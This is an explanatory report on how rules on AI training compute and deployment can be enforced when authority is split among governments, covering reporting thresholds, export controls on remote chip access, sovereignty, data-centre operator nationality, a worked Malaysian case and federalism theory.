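# Enforcing Rules on AI Compute and Deployment Where Authority Is Divided

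## What an AI rule needs to be enforced, and how authority gets divided

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to both the development and the use of a model. Training takes more computation than any other part of development. During training, a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, as it processes large amounts of text, images or other data. Deployment means making the trained model available for use. The developer can offer it as a hosted service, which customers reach over the internet while the model stays on the company's machines, or publish the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run.

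Both stages depend on compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips and data centres that supply it. Developers often rent their compute. An operator is the company that runs a data centre or sells its computing power, and it may neither own nor use the chips. So the company under a legal duty is often not the one that keeps the logs or can switch off the machines.

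Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so legislators have used the size of a run to trigger legal duties. A training threshold is the amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the main examples. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 and requires safety evaluations above it. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, uses 10^26 and requires transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code, and finds that none of them imposes duties on inference, the computation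 a model performs each time it answers a user.

### Two sample rules and three powers

Two short rules illustrate most of the difficulties of enforcement. The reporting rule is "report any training run above 10^26 operations". The identity rule is "do not offer a dangerous capability to users whose identity has not been checked". A dangerous capability might be practical help with designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks.

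The reporting rule applies to a small number of developers, before their models have any customers. The identity rule applies to whoever serves the model, which may be a different company. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who serves it, the users who query it, and anyone else who fine-tunes it (trains it a little further for a new purpose). Checking customers also differs between selling computing time and serving a model. An operator that sells months of computing time has a few large customers who are easy to identify. A deployer handles many small requests, many of them generated by other programs, and one person can spread a task over several accounts.

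To enforce either rule, someone has to see a violation, decide that it is one, and compel a remedy.

A training run large enough to fall under the reporting rule should be easy to see, unless it is split among operators. On Rahman's figures, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, a developer needs roughly 32,000 of them for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that operators already record chip-hours, hardware types and power draw for billing, so a job of that size leaves traces. But each operator sees only its own customers. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the language model BLOOM could have passed for 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. With a reporting threshold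 of 10^23, no operator holding one of those jobs would have noticed anything reportable.

Even if an authority gathers all 58 records, it still has to decide whether they make up one training run and whether later fine-tuning adds to the total, and its finding has to bind the company. The identity rule raises harder questions of this sort. Experts may disagree on whether a capability is dangerous, and it may be unclear whether a working telephone number counts as an identity check.

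The remedy might be a late report, a fine or an order to stop. Fines look weak at this scale. At the $25,000 per chip that Rahman assumes, 32,000 H100s cost $800 million, so a single $1 million penalty is 0.125% of the cost of the chips. An order to the operator has more force, because whoever holds the chips can cut off the network or the power. But the government that can fine the developer may not be able to give orders to the operator, and a government that cannot see the records can make little use of either power.

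### Why rules attach to compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of the argument for governing AI through its hardware. Chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, are hard to copy. The paper names four properties that make compute a good point of intervention: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

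They also explained why rules on deployment would not be enough. One copy of a trained model runs on fairly little compute, so once thieves or the developer have spread the parameters, regulators cannot find every machine that runs them. A government could enforce the identity rule against every hosted service and still miss a stolen copy. Some of the severe risks can also arise while a company uses a model internally, before it has outside users. Some of the four properties have held up better than others since 2024.

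**Detectability.** Large training runs needed thousands of chips close together, in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They conceded that finding a data centre does not show which models it hosts, and that some sites might be underground or inside other industrial plants.

Newer training methods need far less communication between chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how this lets large cloud companies spread one run over several distant clusters and lets communities pool their machines over the internet. Spreading a run over a company's own clusters hardly hides it. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research institute Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, or more than 800 megawatts per site.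 It expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Small scattered clusters are a greater worry, because Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could use clusters too small to register and still exceed every threshold now in law, though exceeding the highest would cost billions. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any run yet completed this way. The largest ordinary projects have probably become easier to spot, but a developer determined to hide has more ways to do it.

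**Excludability.** A chip has finite capacity, and its holder can refuse to share it. Export controls depend on this, but for some years they left a gap for remote access, in which a user rents the computing power of chips in a distant data centre without receiving the chips. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US officials had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller shipped nothing to the user.

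The US Commerce Department has since moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip power that officials can add up across many chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country on a US restricted list. An H100 rates a little under 16,000 TPP, so the threshold is about 760 of them. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later changes whom it serves. In principle, this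 makes compute much more excludable than it was. However, WilmerHale raises a doubt about the rule's legal basis, because the department had earlier backed a bill to give it this authority, apparently on the premise that it needed one.

**Quantifiability.** Officials can still count chips, but the count has become a weaker guide to danger. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less computation. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to teach a smaller one that stays below the reporting threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari adds the effect of inference. In an illustrative example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts at each question, which would put the second model a hundredfold below the threshold.

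Developers report their own training compute, and Ansari's hardware paper found no independent technical check on those reports in the EU, the United States or Britain. H100s contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software.

**Concentration.** Sastry and colleagues treated the narrow supply chain as supporting the other three properties, since goods that few firms can make are easier to track and withhold. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. The Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. The US firm Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI.

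China is investing heavily to escape this dependence. Ansari reports that some assessments put it generations behind in key equipment, while others put its chips near parity with recent Western designs. If the more optimistic assessments are right, rules that rely on a few suppliers will work only for a limited time. Even now, those suppliers answer to several governments. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country could control the whole chain, from minerals and energy through chips to finished applications.

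### How authority divides

Authority can be divided among levels of government within one country. The United States dropped its federal reporting threshold in January 2025, and California legislated its own threshold later that year. California can fine a developer but cannot set the country's export policy, and a county may have more say than the state or federal government over whether a data centre is built. Political scientists use the term polycentric governance for rule by several decision-making centres that are formally independent and adjust to one another.

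Rival states divide authority differently. Each may have all three powers, but only in its own territory, and no court or police force has authority over both. If two rivals both adopted the reporting rule, each would have to trust the other's figures or find a way to check them, and each would have reasons to hide its most advanced work.

A third division is between a recognised government and a de facto authority, which controls territory and people without general recognition as their government. The recognised government can pass the identity rule and sign treaties about it, but it cannot send inspectors into that territory. The de facto authority can inspect a building there and cut its power, though other states may refuse to treat its orders as law.

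These divisions overlap. Several governments may have a legal claim over the same data centre, each based on a different fact, such as where the machines stand or where the operator has its headquarters.

### Four senses of sovereignty

Sovereignty, the usual word for a state's authority over its territory, tends to hide how that authority is divided. The political scientist Stephen Krasner separated the word's meanings in his 1999 book *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four meanings and calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". He also separates authority, the acknowledged right to act, from control, the ability to make the action effective.

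International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which Taiwan largely lacks. Krasner's *Recognition: Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* (2013) counted about 20 states that recognised the government in Taipei, and they recognised it as the government of China. A treaty on chip production open only to recognised states would therefore leave out the government of the island where TSMC is based. One way around this is a law like the one the United States passed in 1979, which lets it deal with Taiwan much as it deals with any state. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies the term more loosely to AI, to include international partnerships that confirm a country's standing in the field, such as an AI guide for small states led by Singapore and Rwanda. This is closer to prestige, since neither country's statehood is in doubt.

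Westphalian sovereignty, which Krasner also calls Vattelian, is freedom from outside interference. Malaysia is fully recognised as a state but has chosen to give up some of this freedom. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes how Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon and Alibaba, which leaves it an alternative if either the United States or China threatens to cut it off. However, American and Chinese law can apply to these companies' data centres in Malaysia. Under the US CLOUD Act, for instance, an American provider must disclose data it controls, wherever it stores them.

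Domestic sovereignty combines organised authority at home with effective control. India's rules of February 2026 require large online platforms to run automated tools that detect illegal material, including images of child sexual abuse. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly carried paid advertisements leading Indian users to such images. The government ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content within a day of the report. Huynh reads the case as authority without control. India could make decisions and give orders, but the detection systems belonged to the company, and the failure was exposed only by a news report.

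Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses a state's borders. The United States was strong in the other three senses of sovereignty but fell short in this one, because American officials could stop chips at the border but had much less control over their computing power once they were abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

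Krasner observes that a state that cannot control what crosses its borders, such as illegal drugs, will probably lose some control inside them as well. The identity rule has the same weakness. Even if a government binds every deployer on its territory, residents can avoid the check if they have access to a foreign service that requires no identification or to an open-weight model with the same capability.

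## Finding out which government can compel whom

Before writing a rule, a government can work out who would have to obey it and who could compel them. It starts by listing the parties a model depends on: the company that designs the chips, the company that makes them, the territory where the data centre stands, the operator, the tenant that rents the machines, the developer that trains the model, and the users. One company may hold several of these roles. Google, for instance, designs chips, runs data centres and trains models.

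For each party, the drafters list every government with a jurisdictional hook, meaning a fact that gives it a legal claim to regulate that party.

The harder step is working out what each of those governments could do if the company refused to obey. A government might inspect the site or its records, fine the company, cut off its chips, electricity or customers, or seize the machines. It helps to name the official who would act and estimate how long the action would take. A run large enough to fall under the reporting rule may last only 90 days. A government that needs a year in foreign courts to obtain the records could still fine the developer afterwards but could not stop the run.

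In their Brookings report, Tanner and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, in which countries map their dependencies layer by layer and then decide where to diversify suppliers. That exercise identifies who could cut a government off, but for enforcement the government needs to know whom it could cut off itself.

### The legal bases for a claim

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) analyses data centres using the principles in the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an American summary of the international rules on jurisdiction. The most familiar principle is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its own soil. Its police can enter a building there without asking anyone abroad. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) describes territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and one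 that small states have as well as large ones.

A state may also claim jurisdiction over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on its territory. The Restatement treats effects as part of the territorial principle, but enforcement can be much harder than for conduct inside the state, because the people and machines responsible may all be in another country. If a foreign chatbot helps someone in France break into a hospital's network, France can claim jurisdiction over the company that runs it. France's ability to collect a fine depends on whether the company has money, staff or customers there.

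Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Operators are therefore useful targets for regulation, since a government can give orders to a company at home about machines it runs abroad. Richardson and colleagues trace the US CLOUD Act and similar Chinese laws partly to nationality and partly to the protective principle, which covers threats from abroad to a state's security. However, a company's nationality can be hard to determine when the company is registered in one country, headquartered in another and owned from a third.

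The last basis, the origin of a product, is the most disputed. US export rules can apply to American chips after their first sale and to some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying the Soviet Union with pipeline equipment based on American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and the United States lifted the measures later that year. The United States has more to withhold with chips, because buyers want each new generation. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

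Any of these bases can support a law about conduct abroad, but a government needs the other state's consent to send officers there to enforce it.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often an operator's nationality gives a foreign government a claim. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases, and they checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, none of them in the United States, with $360 billion in recorded investment.

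The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
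| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company in another country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fairly few of these projects, but they run the large ones. To estimate a worldwide share, Richardson and colleagues also used a market-research estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If US companies operate 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could have a claim over about 76 per cent of the total.

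That figure is much less certain because the operators of some projects are unknown. The calculation assigns none of the investment in those projects to US companies. If US companies ran all of them, their share of the sample would rise from 48 to 84 per cent, and the worldwide figure from 76 to about 93 per cent. US companies account for about 75 per cent of the investment in projects with a known operator, so Richardson and colleagues suggest that their main estimate may be too low.

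But the unidentified operators may differ from the known ones, and many could be domestic. The researchers began with a list of ten American companies, twelve Chinese ones and four from elsewhere, and news reports are more likely to name Microsoft than a little-known local firm. The sample also covers China poorly, which would overstate the American share worldwide. So 48 per cent is a reasonable minimum for these 775 projects, but 76 per cent is not a minimum for the world.

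The paper's figure for foreign companies also needs correcting. Richardson and colleagues write that these companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment, which is the sum of the American and Chinese shares. But most of the Chinese share is inside China, and Chinese companies abroad account for only 1 per cent of the investment. Counting the Chinese companies that operate at home as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49 per cent and raises the domestic share from 11 to about 15 per cent.

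The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and construction has sped up since. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, governments and their partners announced more sovereign AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The data are incomplete even for 2024. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries, and Malaysia was not one of them, although Amazon and Alibaba both have data centres there.

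### The Oxford censuses of cloud regions

Researchers at Oxford counted only what the largest cloud companies offer for sale. These companies divide their networks into cloud regions, each a cluster of connected data centres named after a nearby city. Customers have to choose a region, so the companies' websites show which types of chip are available in each one.

In their first census, in October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded the cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong and Taiwan separately. Thirty of those countries had regions with AI chips. Seventeen, which the researchers called the "Compute North", had the Nvidia A100 or H100, the chips then best suited to training large models. The other 13, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which the researchers considered more useful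 for running models than for training them. They called the rest of the world, where these providers had no AI chips, the "Compute Desert".

They concluded from this that a Compute North country could require an audit before a developer trains a model in its data centres, while a Compute South country could mainly control which models run on its territory. Compute South countries may have somewhat more influence than that, because the OECD's *AI compute*, an automated successor to the census, rates the V100 as capable of fine-tuning. A country with only these chips could therefore also set conditions on how developers adapt existing models.

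The method's main weakness is that a website shows which types of chip a region has but not how many. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but the H100 was available in eight of the American regions and none of the Chinese ones. Specialists the researchers interviewed also expected American regions to hold more chips of any given type. The first census left out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta.

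The second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), added three European providers, which brought the coverage to about 70 per cent of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, spread over 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries could support training and nine could only run models. Some of the increase since 2023 may reflect the extra providers.

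Hawkins and colleagues separated three levels of control: the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the service provider, and the nationality of the chip vendor. The American share rises at each level. The United States hosts 26 of the 132 regions with AI chips, or 20 per cent. US companies run 87 of them, or 66 per cent, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. For chip vendors, Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts the American share above 95 per cent. That figure is probably also a share of regions, since the Hawkins census did not count chips.

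The European Union hosts 27 regions with AI chips, one more than the United States, but European companies run only six such regions worldwide. Foreign companies therefore operate at least 21 of the 27.

Hawkins and colleagues argue that the most relevant level of control depends on what a government wants to do. For enforcement, a government that wants to inspect machines needs them on its territory, and one that wants records of who rented them needs authority over the provider. Control over the chip vendor is most useful for limiting how much computing capacity anyone can add later.

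### A worked case: one data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 32,000 H100s, which an American company designed and a Taiwanese company made. A Singaporean company operates the site. The tenant, a Chinese developer, trains a model there and then offers it to users in the European Union.

| Party | Government and basis of its claim | What it could do in practice | Where its power stops |
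|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | United States: nationality and product origin | Fine the designer; block new chips, parts and support | It cannot enter the site or easily stop chips that already work |
| Chip maker | Taiwan: territory and nationality | Inspect the factory; halt future shipments | It has little hold on chips already sold |
| Host territory | Malaysia: territory | Enter and inspect; cut the power; seize machines | It may not be able to tell what the chips are computing |
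| Operator | Singapore: nationality | Demand records; order the company to suspend the tenant; fine it | Its inspectors need Malaysia's consent to visit |
| Tenant and developer | China: nationality | Order the company to stop, to hand over the model or to withhold information | It has no physical control of the machines |
| Users | European Union: effects and territory | Fine the developer; bar the service from the market | It acts after training, and a fine needs assets within reach |

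If Malaysia adopts the reporting rule, its inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity meter, which is enough to show that a run above 10^26 operations is possible. To show that one tenant used the chips for a single job, they need the operator's logs, which may be in Singapore. Singapore could demand those logs from the company's head office but would need Malaysia's help to check them against the machines. Together, the two governments could probably enforce the rule within the 90 days. If either acted alone, the operator could delay by citing the other country's law.

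The identity rule depends more on Europe. The operator knows its tenant but not the tenant's customers, so an order to the Singaporean company would achieve little unless it cut off the whole service. If the developer has revenue or an office in Europe, the EU can act against it directly. If it has neither, blocking the service may be the only measure left, and users can get round a block.

The United States appears near the top of the table because its legal claim over the chips applies wherever they go. Its new remote-access rule also gives it a claim over the rental, because this site is more than 40 times the size at which a supplier needs a licence. But it has no inspectors in the building, and its strongest threat is to refuse the operator's next order of chips. That threat will worry a company that plans to expand more than one that already has the chips it needs.

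Malaysia has the most direct physical power but may be the least willing to use it, because the operator could take its next project to Indonesia. Malaysia may also have some room to bargain because it has access to both American and Chinese cloud companies. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, makes this argument about countries in that position.

A real arrangement of this kind is harder to put in a table. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes plans by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a company called Aolani Cloud. US rules barred exporting these chips to China. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* calls Aolani a Malaysian operator, while Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance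 to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that it has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands.

In principle, then, the Cayman Islands may have a nationality claim over part of one of the region's larger AI clusters, though nobody would expect them to enforce a training rule. Aolani is also not among the nine providers in the second Oxford census, so a government that relied on the census alone would not have known that the cluster existed.

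### When an operator receives opposite orders

The main error in this kind of mapping is to mistake a legal claim for actual control. The 76 per cent figure from Richardson and colleagues counts possible claims, and they say that control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. The error is hard to notice in ordinary times because operators obey the rules of every country where they do business, but it becomes obvious when one government orders something that another forbids.

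Cloud companies in Europe have dealt for years with the question of which government can compel them. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not cover data in Ireland. The Irish government told the American courts that it would consider a request under the two countries' legal-assistance treaty. Microsoft won on appeal in 2016. While the case was before the Supreme Court in 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the point in American law in the prosecutors' favour.

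The Act could not settle the point in European law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad, and a company that transfers data unlawfully risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An American provider can therefore be penalised at home for refusing a demand and in Europe for meeting it. Both governments have a valid claim over the data, one based on the company's nationality and the other on territory.

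When governments give a company conflicting orders, which one it follows depends largely on what each government could do to it and how soon. An American provider has its headquarters and senior executives in the United States, where a judge can hold it in contempt within weeks, whereas a European data-protection case can take years. In June 2025 a senior lawyer for Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French data to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had not happened.

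Microsoft and Amazon have promised in their contracts to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. They would have little need to promise to contest orders that could not bind them, and Meinhardt and colleagues read the promises as an admission that "sovereign" cloud products, which keep data in Europe under extra controls, remain exposed to American law.

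Storing the data locally removes only one of the grounds on which a government can compel a provider. An article in Lawfare points out that some of these products promise staff who are based in Europe, but not necessarily European citizens. An American employee in Frankfurt is still subject to American law. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act also tries to change the operator's nationality. According to Huynh, the Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses.

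Encryption is another option. Microsoft lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so the company cannot read their data even if a court orders it to. This protects a hospital's records better than a promise does, but it does not protect against an order to suspend the service. It also makes the reporting rule harder to enforce, because an operator that cannot read a tenant's data can only infer what the tenant is training from chip-hours and power use.

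## Deciding which rules must be uniform and which can differ

Several governments may be able to compel the same company, but they do not all need the same rule. Two countries can require different identity documents without much harm, but if one requires none, users in the other may go there for the service. Economists and political scientists studied this problem long before AI, mostly for pollution, policing and water supply.

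### Matching a rule to the area it affects

Wallace Oates gave the standard economic answer in 1972 with his decentralisation theorem. If the benefits of a public service stay inside one jurisdiction, and a central government cannot provide it more cheaply, then letting each local government choose its own level of service is at least as efficient as imposing any single level on all of them. Tastes and costs differ from place to place, so a uniform level gives some places too much and others too little.

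*Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) explains that central governments seldom set a different level of service for each place, though in theory they could, because they lack local information and voters press them to treat every area alike. Oates's guideline is to give each service to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both the service's benefits and its costs.

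Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, applied this reasoning to pollution. He wrote Q_i for environmental quality in place i and e_i for the emissions there, and described three cases:

- **Global pollution:** Q_i = f(E), where E is total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever a factory emits it. No local government controls its own outcome, so the central government should set the rule.
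- **Local pollution:** Q_i = g(e_i). Drinking water and household refuse come close to this, and local governments can set their own standards.
- **Pollution that drifts:** Q_i = h(e_1, e_2, ..., e_n). Acid rain depends on where the emissions occur as well as how large they are. Oates considered this the most common case. It usually calls for some central action, but a uniform standard is inefficient because a tonne emitted upwind of a city does more damage than a tonne that blows out to sea.

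A data centre's noise is a local problem, while its carbon emissions are a global one. But larger spillovers across borders do not always strengthen the case for central control. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) presents a model in which they can favour local choice when local governments spend more than the centre would, because residents then also benefit from their neighbours' higher spending.

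Political scientists approached the question through city government. Reformers in the United States wanted to merge the many small governments of each large urban area into a single government, which critics nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that a polycentric system might work just as well, and that whether its members behaved as a coherent system could only be learned by studying the particular case. McGinnis, who later worked on a formal definition of "polycentric", likewise does not make an orderly outcome part of the definition.

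The 1961 article sometimes favours larger governments, because a government's boundaries have to contain the events it wants to control. Pasadena suffered from severe smog, but no single city in southern California covered enough of the region's air to do much about it. The region therefore organised county pollution districts, and when these also proved too small, the state took a larger part. But a very large government can be slow to deal with local problems. Residents might wait two or three years for it to repair a pavement, even if they were paying for the work themselves.

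Ostrom and colleagues also distinguished choosing a service from producing it. From 1954, the small city of Lakewood bought services from Los Angeles County, which came to charge for policing by the patrol car. Similarly, a small country could adopt the reporting rule and hire a larger country's experts to check the figures.

They expected voluntary cooperation where costs and benefits were spread evenly. Neighbouring cities readily agreed to help one another with large fires, because a fire could break out in any of them. Where one community gains less than the others, it may refuse to pay its share, and an authority then has to settle the dispute and enforce the result. California's state courts did this for cities that pumped water from the same underground basins.

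Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage shared resources without a central authority. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, describes experiments in which people took less from a common resource once they could talk to one another, even though nothing they said was binding. It also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the assumption that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), Ostrom argued that a single global policy was unlikely to win enough trust. She expected more from small and medium-sized units, provided that information networks and monitoring linked them.

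Rival states that hide their training runs from one another do not meet that condition. Climate policy is a closer precedent than irrigation, and its record is mixed. *A Polycentric Approach to Global Climate Governance* describes many climate initiatives by governments, cities and companies, but finds that the world still lacked coordinated action on the scale needed to limit warming to 2°C.

### Experiments and races between jurisdictions

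In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Oates gives a successful example in *Environmental Federalism*. State and local governments tried out emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute, and found flaws in its design. Oates doubts that Congress would have adopted its national programme against acid rain in 1990 without that experience.

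Brandeis's phrase about risk is an important condition. If California designs a reporting form badly, developers waste some time and other states can learn from the mistake. But if a state lets a company publish a model that helps people make pathogens, the rest of the country shares the risk.

Economic theory does not settle whether letting local rules differ causes a race to the bottom, which is the usual argument against it. In such a race, governments compete for investment by lowering taxes and relaxing rules, and all of them end up with weaker protection than their residents want. Oates describes models in which competition leads each jurisdiction to choose an efficient standard. These models assume many small jurisdictions that do not react strategically to their neighbours and can tax both firms and residents for the services they use. If the jurisdictions can tax only capital, which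 is free to leave, their standards tend to be too lax. In a simulation by Ian Parry that Oates cites, the typical loss from tax competition was only about 3 per cent of the revenue raised.

American air pollution provides some evidence on whether states race to the bottom. If they had been racing, their air should have kept getting worse until the federal government imposed national standards in 1970. Emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide did grow until then, but emissions of particulates had been falling since the late 1940s, and 82 local control programmes were in place by 1956. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental powers back to the states, and Oates found no sign of a race in three studies covering those years. In one of them, states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours tightened their rules, but lax neighbours had no apparent effect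 on their spending.

The legal scholar Revesz also rejects the race to the bottom as a general argument for federal minimum standards, but he accepts the case for federal action on pollution that crosses state lines. Competition can also push standards up. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) covers both races to laxity and races to strictness. For example, a county might ban data centres in the hope that its neighbour will host them.

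This evidence is only moderately reassuring for AI. A factory is expensive to move, but a developer that rents its compute can do its next training run in another country. Spending on pollution control also reflects how states behave on the whole, while for some AI rules a single lax jurisdiction may be enough to make every other jurisdiction's rules ineffective.

A large market's strict rule can also spread to places that never adopted it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing in ProMarket, describe this "Brussels effect". If making separate versions of a product costs more than meeting the strictest standard everywhere, a company may sell one version worldwide. Apple moved its chargers to USB-C globally after the EU required it. Governments can also copy a rule, as when California's 1967 vehicle emissions standards became the basis for later federal ones.

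Lancieri and colleagues are less confident about AI, because Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some of their latest models in Europe. The effect probably also depends on the kind of rule. A developer trains one model for all markets, so a training requirement affects the version sold everywhere. The identity rule is less likely to spread this way, because a developer can easily switch on an identity check in one country and leave it off in another.

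### The case for and against central AI governance

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked how much authority over AI one global institution should have. They drew their evidence from earlier treaties and international bodies. Their case in favour can be set out in four premises:

1. Many AI problems are connected. A rule on computing power, for example, affects almost every use of AI.
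2. Separate bodies that deal with connected problems can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to amend the treaty.
3. One body costs less to fund and attend than many, which helps poorer states and civil society groups take part.
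4. A strong central body influences rules outside its own field. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO).

If all four hold, a central institution should produce more consistent rules and have more power to apply them. The case against it also has four premises:

1. Large agreements are slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties.
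2. AI changes quickly, and a few states and companies hold most of the technology and expertise. Both facts make a slow process worse.
3. Wide membership tends to weaken the rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations, partly so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval.
4. A central institution is hard to reform and gives lobbyists a single target. If it fails without collapsing, it can block better efforts.

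If these premises hold, a central institution could be set up late, have little power and still be hard to replace. Cihon and colleagues called a badly designed central institution "a fate worse than fragmentation".

Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The 1986 trade round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of countries does not explain all of the delay. The WTO's influence on environmental treaties shows that it is powerful, but an environmental negotiator would be unlikely to see that as a benefit.

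Two further considerations can count for or against keeping institutions separate. Separate institutions sometimes learn to coordinate, as trade agreements did before they came together in the WTO, though this took decades. They also allow forum shopping, in which a government or campaign group takes an issue to whichever body suits it. Rich countries used forum shopping to move intellectual property into trade bodies despite poorer countries' protests, and campaigners against landmines used it to get around a stalled UN forum and obtain a treaty banning the weapons.

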